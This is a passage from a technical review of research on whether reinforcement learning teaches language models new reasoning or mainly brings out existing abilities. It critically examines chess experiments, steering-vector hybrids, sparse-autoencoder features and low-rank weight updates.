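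Sun and colleagues also trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The training problems covered six skills, such as handling gravity or a moving container. After RL, the model solved 60–70% of problems for several pairs of skills it had not been trained to combine, compared with almost none before. This contrasts with the results on separate mathematical skills. They suggest that skills are easier to combine in code because a program can join ready-made parts. When the test required a different kind of solution, as with balls that repeat the same path forever, accuracy stayed near zero. *OMEGA* likewise reports accuracy near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

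### Chess moves before and after RL

Chess lies between artificial puzzles and ordinary language. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters in the three stages typical of language models. They first pretrained the models on human games from the website Lichess, written as sequences of moves. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, with examples built from continuations sampled from a pretrained model. Finally, reinforcement learning (RL) with GRPO rewarded the models for playing every move of a puzzle's solution correctly. No board position appeared in more than one of the pretraining, RL and test sets.

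RL consistently improved pass@1. Pass@16 rose for the 20-million-parameter model, but for larger models it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining often improved the larger models' pass@16 more than using the same amount of compute for RL.

A position usually has only a few dozen legal moves, so the researchers could estimate the probability of every one. They averaged each move's probability over 128 samples of the written analysis, in a 50-million-parameter model, and looked for three kinds of change:

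- The correct move was already among the three most probable and gained probability.
- The correct move had a probability below 5%, and RL brought it into the top three.
- The correct move stayed outside the top three, while the model's favourite wrong move gained probability.

The first kind dominated on easy puzzles, and the other two became more common on hard ones. This helps explain why pass@16 stayed flat. RL made some hard puzzles solvable but pushed the model further towards a wrong move on others.

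One of the hardest puzzles shows both effects. The correct move is from b6 to e3. The pretrained model almost never chose it and gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move, from d6 to e5. Supervised fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves but left the correct one unlikely. Over 750 steps of RL, the correct move became the most likely, though a different wrong move, from b6 to b4, also kept a considerable share of the probability.

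Shen and colleagues then tested whether RL had only sharpened the fine-tuned model by raising all its move probabilities to the same power, as power sampling does with whole responses. The best-fitting power after 750 steps was 1.35, so there was some sharpening on average, but it accounted for only 17% of the JS divergence between the two models' moves. Uniform sharpening therefore describes RL's effect poorly. RL could still have reweighted the fine-tuned model's moves unevenly, because a reward for correct moves should raise the probabilities of some unlikely moves and not others.

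The low-probability moves were also not very hard to find. A move with a 4% probability has a 48% chance of appearing in 16 samples, and even choosing legal moves at random would find the correct one fairly often. Raising such a move to first place is a real change in judgement, but the move is much easier to discover than a long solution that the base model has never completed.

After RL, the model played better and covered more alternative moves in its written analyses, and the moves were better according to the chess engine Stockfish. It did not search more deeply, though, and few analyses followed the correct line for four steps. RL had improved the model's choice of candidate moves more than its ability to look ahead.

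### Applying the results to larger models

The experiments that control all the training data use small models and narrow tasks, and results can change with model size even within one study. In *Echo Chamber*, RL usually led 150-million-parameter models to answer in TinyGSM's program code. With all three collections in pretraining, the 1-billion-parameter model instead shifted to ordinary language, although that was its rarest format before RL and less accurate than TinyGSM's. In chess, only the smallest model in the RL comparison clearly improved its pass@16. Inferring from a small model which strategy a large one will use after RL, or how much coverage it will gain, is therefore risky.

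The general relationship between pretraining and RL may carry over better from chess to language models. In chess, models that predicted human moves better, as measured by pretraining loss, reached higher accuracy after the same amount of RL. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL. Shen and colleagues found the same two patterns in a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. They measured only pass@1 in that test, so it does not show whether RL also made nearly absent solutions more likely.

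Large models probably have many more of the necessary ingredients, since their pretraining data cover most textbook methods and many examples of how to combine them. This also makes it harder to find tasks on which a gain must come from new reasoning. Such tasks would have to be unfamiliar and just beyond what the base model can solve, with a checker that can verify the steps as well as the answer. The circuit experiment comes closest to meeting these requirements, but its designers knew which shortcuts would help and set the token limit to make them necessary. In ordinary mathematics, a model can often get the reward by writing a longer solution with familiar steps, so training may do much less to encourage shortcuts.

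New procedures are also unusually easy to recognise in the artificial tasks. In the grammar, a program can list the rules and label every valid shortcut. In a mathematical proof, a useful new step might be a change of notation, a lemma or an analogy with another field, and no one could tell that it was new by checking a list of rules. The experiments show that RL can assemble known steps into procedures that were missing from the training data, but they provide little evidence that it can do so when the steps themselves are missing.

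## Looking inside the model

Researchers can also compare a model before and after RL by reading the numbers the network computes as it processes text, or by comparing its weights. They have found that RL changes a model's internals much less than training it to imitate another model's responses. Pushing a base model's internal state in the right direction at the right moment also recovers much of the improvement from RL. Both results favour the view that RL mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, though a small internal change can still make a large difference to what a model can do. One study found internal features that seem to appear only during RL, but its method can't show that the base model lacked them.

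### Tools for comparing networks

For every token, each layer of a network computes a list of numbers, the hidden states of earlier sections, which researchers also call *activations*. Three tools help to interpret them:

- A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of activations to predict something about the text, such as whether a calculation contains an error. It can reveal whether RL made this information easier to read, but not whether the model uses it.
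- A **steering vector** is a list of numbers that a program adds to the activations to bring about a behaviour. If adding one makes a base model check its work, the base model's weights can already carry out the check.
- A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a second network that describes each list of activations as a mix of a few *features* from a fixed dictionary. Many features have a recognisable meaning, so researchers can track which ones grow stronger during RL.

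### Rebuilding an RL-tuned model from its base

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild trained models from their base models. They used two components: a set of reasoning operations, and a rule for when to use each one. The method has three steps:

1. **Finding the operations.** Each trained model answered about 12,000 exam questions from many subjects. The researchers averaged the activations over each sentence and trained an SAE with a very small dictionary on the averages. This gave 5 to 15 categories per model, which a language model then named. Examples are "Problem Decomposition", "Performing Calculations" and "Answer Declaration".
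2. **Building the vectors.** The base model read the trained model's responses, and the researchers marked every position where its top choice differed from the token in the text. The SAE assigned each of these positions to a category. For each category, the researchers trained one steering vector that made the base model more likely to predict the trained model's token. A small network learned how strongly to apply it.
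3. **Running the hybrid.** Both models read the same text. Where their top choices agree, the program writes that token. Where they differ, the trained model's activations determine the category, the program adds the matching vector to the base model's activations, and the base model picks the token.

In the token-swapping experiments, the RL-tuned model supplied tokens directly. Here it only determines where to steer and with which vector.

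The researchers tested nine pairs of models on GSM8K, the 500-problem MATH subset and 1,000 other MATH problems. Four of the trained models belong to Open-Reasoner-Zero, a family made by applying RL directly to Qwen2.5 base models. Four had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had been through imitation first and then RL. Accuracy in this table is for the MATH subset:

| Training | Base model | Base | Hybrid | Trained model | Recovery rate | Average recovery, three benchmarks |
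|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% | 95% |
| RL | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% | 81% |
| RL | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% | 62% |
| RL | Qwen2.5-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 68% |
| Imitation | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% | −2% |
| Imitation | Llama-3.1-8B | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% | −3% |
| Imitation | Qwen2.5-14B | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18% | 19% |
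| Imitation | Qwen2.5-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 20% |
| Imitation, then RL | Qwen2.5-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 20% |

On average, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gain from RL. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for imitation, which fits the table only if QwQ-32B counts as an imitation model; the four models trained purely by imitation average about 8%. The most informative comparison is between two 32-billion-parameter models, one trained by RL alone and the other by imitation alone, because they started from the same base model and reached similar accuracy. On the MATH subset, steering recovered 60% of the RL model's gain and 15% of the imitation model's.

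Control experiments on two of the RL pairs confirmed that the choice of vector matters. The full method recovered about 77% of the gain on GSM8K and the MATH subset. Picking a category at random lowered this to 20–28%, and replacing the trained vectors with random ones made the hybrids worse than the base models. Steering at random positions recovered 28% for the larger model but nothing for the smaller one.

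In one example, the task is to find the largest possible $|a| + |b| + |c|$ given that $ax^2 + bx + c$ stays between −1 and 1 for all $x$ from 0 to 1. The base model got it wrong. The hybrid first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, then tried $a = 8$, $b = -8$, $c = 1$ and got the correct answer, 17. Its response neither derives these values nor proves that no others do better, so the base model may have memorized them. Steering seems to have led the hybrid to try again.

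### Does RL only teach a model when to reason?

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use operations its base model already has, whereas imitating a stronger model teaches new ones. The first half of this conclusion is well supported. The hybrid runs on the base model's own weights, and adding a vector can't build a long new computation, so the base model must have been able to carry out the operations once something triggered them.

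However, these operations are very broad. Any base model trained on a lot of mathematics can calculate, split a problem into parts and state an answer, so finding these abilities is not surprising. A new strategy could consist of the same operations in a new order. The novelty would then lie in the timing, which the hybrid gets from the RL-tuned model.

As with token swapping, the choice of when to apply each vector can carry a lot of information. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors, applied to between 5% and 12% of tokens, could not dictate correct answers. But steering 12% of a 500-token response means choosing among ten categories 60 times, which allows $10^{60}$ possible sequences. The vectors probably don't encode solutions, but their small number doesn't rule it out.

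The share of the gain recovered, 76% on average, also differed between small and large models. On the two sets of MATH problems, the hybrids recovered 83% to 107% of the gain for the two smallest RL-tuned models but only about half for the two largest. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 14 percentage points of the gain on the MATH subset remain unexplained. They could reflect new operations, or existing ones that a single vector per category can't trigger precisely enough.

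Part of what the hybrids recovered may be easy to obtain in other ways. The base models and hybrids got a bare question-and-answer prompt, while the trained models got an instruction to reason step by step. Wang and colleagues recovered RL's whole gain on the MATH subset for some models by fixing the first two tokens, without running an RL-tuned model alongside. The control experiments didn't test a fixed opening like this, so it is unclear how much the vectors would add to one.

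The evidence that imitation teaches new operations is weaker because, as the researchers acknowledge, low recovery could also mean that the method worked badly. For the 14-billion-parameter imitation model, two categories, "Problem Restatement" and "Metacognitive Markers", accounted for 99% of the steered positions on the MATH subset. A hybrid steered almost entirely to restate the problem and comment on its progress would recover little of the gain, whether or not the base model had the other skills.

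### Features that appear during RL

The strongest opposing claim, that RL does add new reasoning, comes from *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH problems for 58 GRPO steps and tracked 24,576 SAE features at 29 points during training. Thirteen features scored near zero early on and clearly positive at the end. The researchers conclude that RL seems to have built these features from scratch, and that the base model lacked the corresponding reasoning behaviours.

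The paper describes four of the 13 features. One responds to the words that introduce a final answer, another to headings such as "Determine the angles", a third to "we can write" before a new equation, and a fourth to words such as "using" and "start". The base model already solved 65% of the MATH subset before RL, so it must have been stating answers and writing equations already. The features could at most be a new way of representing these behaviours inside the network.

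The near-zero scores don't show that the features were inactive either, because the score measures how selective a feature is:

$$s_i = \frac{\mu_i^{+}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{+}}\, H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu_i^{-}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{-}}$$

Here $\mu_i^{+}$ is the average activation of feature $i$ on a chosen list of reasoning words, and $\mu_i^{-}$ is its average on all other tokens. $H_i$ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how evenly the feature responds to different groups of reasoning words. $\alpha$ sets how much this evenness counts. Suppose $H_i$ is 1 and a feature makes up 0.02% of all activation on reasoning words and 0.02% on other tokens. Its score is zero, even though it is active on both. If RL raises its share on reasoning words to 0.05%, the score becomes positive and the feature appears to have emerged.

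The researchers' method of obtaining features also favours finding new ones. They trained the SAE only on activations from the final RL-tuned model, so its dictionary describes that model best. The base model may represent "we can write" in a slightly different direction that the dictionary doesn't include. A *crosscoder*, which is a dictionary trained on both models together, would be a fairer test. The first model they tracked had already been through two RL steps, though these probably changed little.

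Selection could also explain some of the pattern. Among 24,576 feature scores that fluctuate during training, some will start near zero and drift upwards regardless of what the model learns. A training run with random rewards would show how many to expect.

A further experiment in the study demonstrates that more new features need not mean better reasoning. The researchers trained separate models on easy, medium and hard problems, where "hard" meant that the base model had failed all eight attempts. They then counted the features that emerged in only one of the three:

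| Training problems | Features that emerged only here | Average accuracy, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 30.9% |
| Easy | 5 | 33.6% |
| Medium | 4 | 38.1% |
| Hard | 35 | 31.9% |

The hard problems produced by far the most new features but almost no improvement. Some of these features promoted words such as "implies" and "assume", which suggests proof-like reasoning, but the researchers consider most of the others statistical artefacts.

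They also tested whether reasoning features could serve as a training signal. They gave more weight to tokens that preceded large changes in these features, and when all responses to a problem got the same reward, they ranked the responses by feature activation instead. Average accuracy was 38.4%. The study gives two figures for ordinary training on the full set, 36.7% and 37.6%, so the benefit was either 1.7 or 0.8 percentage points. The features may therefore be somehow connected to good reasoning, but this doesn't establish that RL created them.

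### How little the weights change

A comparison of weights doesn't depend on a dictionary of features. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that RL's changes are concentrated in a small part of a model's weights. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, asked how complicated the changes are. A network stores its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Subtracting a base model's matrix from the RL-tuned model's gives the update $\Delta W$, which a standard method called *singular value decomposition* splits into simple pieces, ordered by size:

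$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

Each piece has *rank one*. When the layer receives a list of activations $x$, the first piece adds $\sigma_1 (v_1 \cdot x)\, u_1$ to the layer's output. A rank-one update therefore works like a steering vector $u_1$ that the layer adds in proportion to how far $x$ points in the direction $v_1$.

Cai and colleagues kept only the largest piece of each matrix's update, scaled it up to the size of the full update and added it to the base model. Across many combinations of model and RL algorithm, the resulting models averaged 99.17% of the RL-tuned models' accuracy. Models trained by SFT or distillation needed many more pieces, and their updates were 10 to 100 times as large.

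The 99% figure is a ratio of accuracies, so it slightly overstates the share of the gain that was recovered. If a base model scores 60% and its RL-tuned successor scores 80%, the base model already has a "relative accuracy" of 75%, and a relative accuracy of 99.17% corresponds to about 97% of the gain. The test also scaled up the largest piece to make up for the smaller ones it removed. Several of the other large pieces brought substantial improvements on their own. RL's update therefore seems to contain overlapping changes that push the model in a similar direction, and the largest one, when amplified, is enough to recover nearly all of the gain.

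The findings of low rank and sparsity both suggest a limited update, but neither property implies the other. A change to every diagonal entry of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix affects one weight in 4,096 but has full rank, while a rank-one change can affect all 16.8 million weights.

RL also tended to keep changing the weights in the direction it had taken early on. Cai and colleagues took weights from the first 40% of a DAPO run on Qwen3-8B-Base and extrapolated the largest pieces of the weight change to the end of training. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 46.3% at the 40% point, 53.3% after extrapolation and 53.4% after the full run. With GRPO, extrapolation raised accuracy from 45.3% to 49.4%, compared with 51.5% after full training. A projection from early weights would probably have missed any new procedure that RL discovered late in the DAPO run. The result may not hold for tasks such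 as the Manufactoria puzzles, where the success rate stayed below 1% for hundreds of steps and then rose abruptly.

On one geometry problem, the base model answers 32/3, while the RL-tuned model and the rank-one version both reach the correct answer, 8. Both correct responses open with "Alright, I have this geometry problem in front of me", but the base model's does not. Cai and colleagues report that the rank-one update needs to change only a few tokens to match the RL-tuned model's performance, which fits the sparse token changes that other researchers measured. Much of the update's effect could therefore come from starting the response better, given how much a fixed opening achieves alone.

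### Changes across the whole network

RL seems to change a model's knowledge of meaning very little. In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned base models and their RL-tuned successors into embedding models. They removed the last layer, combined the remaining activations into one list of numbers per text, and trained both models in each pair the same way to place similar texts close together. For four RLVR pairs on three benchmarks, the score differences ranged from −0.26 to +0.67 points. One pair of models before and after SFT differed by −12 points on a multilingual benchmark, but by less than one point on the other two.

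The contrast with SFT therefore depends on one model and one benchmark. The additional training could also have hidden differences between the two models in each pair, since the researchers found that it made them more alike. Before this training, the overall arrangement of the two models' activations was similar, but RL had changed which activations were nearest neighbours. Embedding benchmarks are also a poor test of reasoning, because learning to check for double counting, for example, doesn't help with judging whether two articles are about the same subject.

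Another study found changes throughout the network. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, treated a model as a graph in which each block of a layer sends its output to later blocks. For every connection, they estimated how much worse the model would predict its own text without it:

$$I(O, H) = -\langle \nabla_H \mathcal{L},\, O \rangle$$

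Here, $O$ is the output that the connection carries, $H$ is the input of the block that receives it, and $\nabla_H \mathcal{L}$ measures how the prediction error $\mathcal{L}$ responds to small changes in $H$. One calculation gives this estimate for all connections, which avoids removing them one by one.

In three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, RL with GRPO or PPO generally made the connections stronger on average and spread importance over more of them. On college mathematics, however, DeepSeek-Math's connections became slightly weaker at three of the four text lengths tested. The changes were weaker or inconsistent in a fourth pair, trained with DPO, a method that learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers.

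The researchers used only questions that both models in a pair answered correctly, so the stronger and more varied activation shows how RL changes the processing of problems the model could already solve, not that it adds new ability. The result is also compatible with a small change in weights, because a change in one layer's output affects the input to every later layer.

### Error detection during RL

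In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested whether a model gets better at recognising mistakes during RL. They studied 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small model from the Allen Institute, between steps 200 and 2,600. They took GSM8K problems that the model had solved and inserted an error into an early step of the solution, for example by adding 3 to a number. The model then wrote the rest, and they used linear probes to predict from its activations whether a solution contained an error.

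The researchers scored the probes by *AUROC*, the probability that a probe rates a random flawed solution as more likely to be flawed than a random sound one, where 0.5 is chance. For the added-3 error, the score stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across all 13 points, with no clear trend. Two other kinds of error gave the same result. As a check on the method, they trained a probe to distinguish early from late versions of the model. It scored 0.93 at the final answer token but was near chance at the reasoning steps. They conclude that RL changes the output without changing how the model represents errors.

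The probes show that information about errors was available throughout, but a model can have this information without using it. RL could make the model use it more often while the probes' scores stayed flat. The share of inserted errors that the model later corrects would be a better measure of this. RL also raised accuracy only from 58.0% to 61.3% in this period, so there was little improvement to explain. There are no measurements from before RL, and some of the change may have happened in the first 200 steps.

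Bangera and Gupta also argue that a rise in pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9% proves that the knowledge was there all along, but a rise can't prove this. The high starting value is evidence that the model could already solve most of the problems, but it was measured after 200 steps of RL. The increase would be evidence that RL had added something if it were large enough to be reliable, but it amounts to only three of the 128 problems in the test. Even if the model gained three problems and lost none, three changes would all go the same way, up or down, a quarter of the time by chance.

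### Why small changes can have large effects

A model's choice between two ways of continuing depends on the difference between their scores. Suppose the base model checks its result 12% of the time, and checking raises its chance of a correct answer from 30% to 80%. It succeeds 36% of the time overall. If RL adds 2 to the score for starting a check, the model checks half the time and succeeds 55% of the time. A single rank-one update could produce this shift. The effects of several such shifts compound over a long solution.

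*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* includes 30 runs that each repeated a single training problem. The base model scored 64.0% on the MATH subset. The best run raised this to 72.0%, about as high as training on the full set, and the worst lowered it to 48.0%. One problem can't teach a model much mathematics, so the best run must mostly have brought out existing ability. Training on one problem can also suppress that ability, as it did in the worst run.

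Cai and colleagues found an even larger effect in Kuhn poker, a very small card game. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by having it play against itself, and its win rate against a Gemini model rose from 3% early in training to 65% at the end. With only the rank-one updates, the final win rate was 62%. A player making random legal moves should win far more than 3% of such short games, so part of the gain probably came from learning to reply in the required format. Neither the size nor the rank of the update shows whether the rest came from a new strategy or from more reliable use of an old one.
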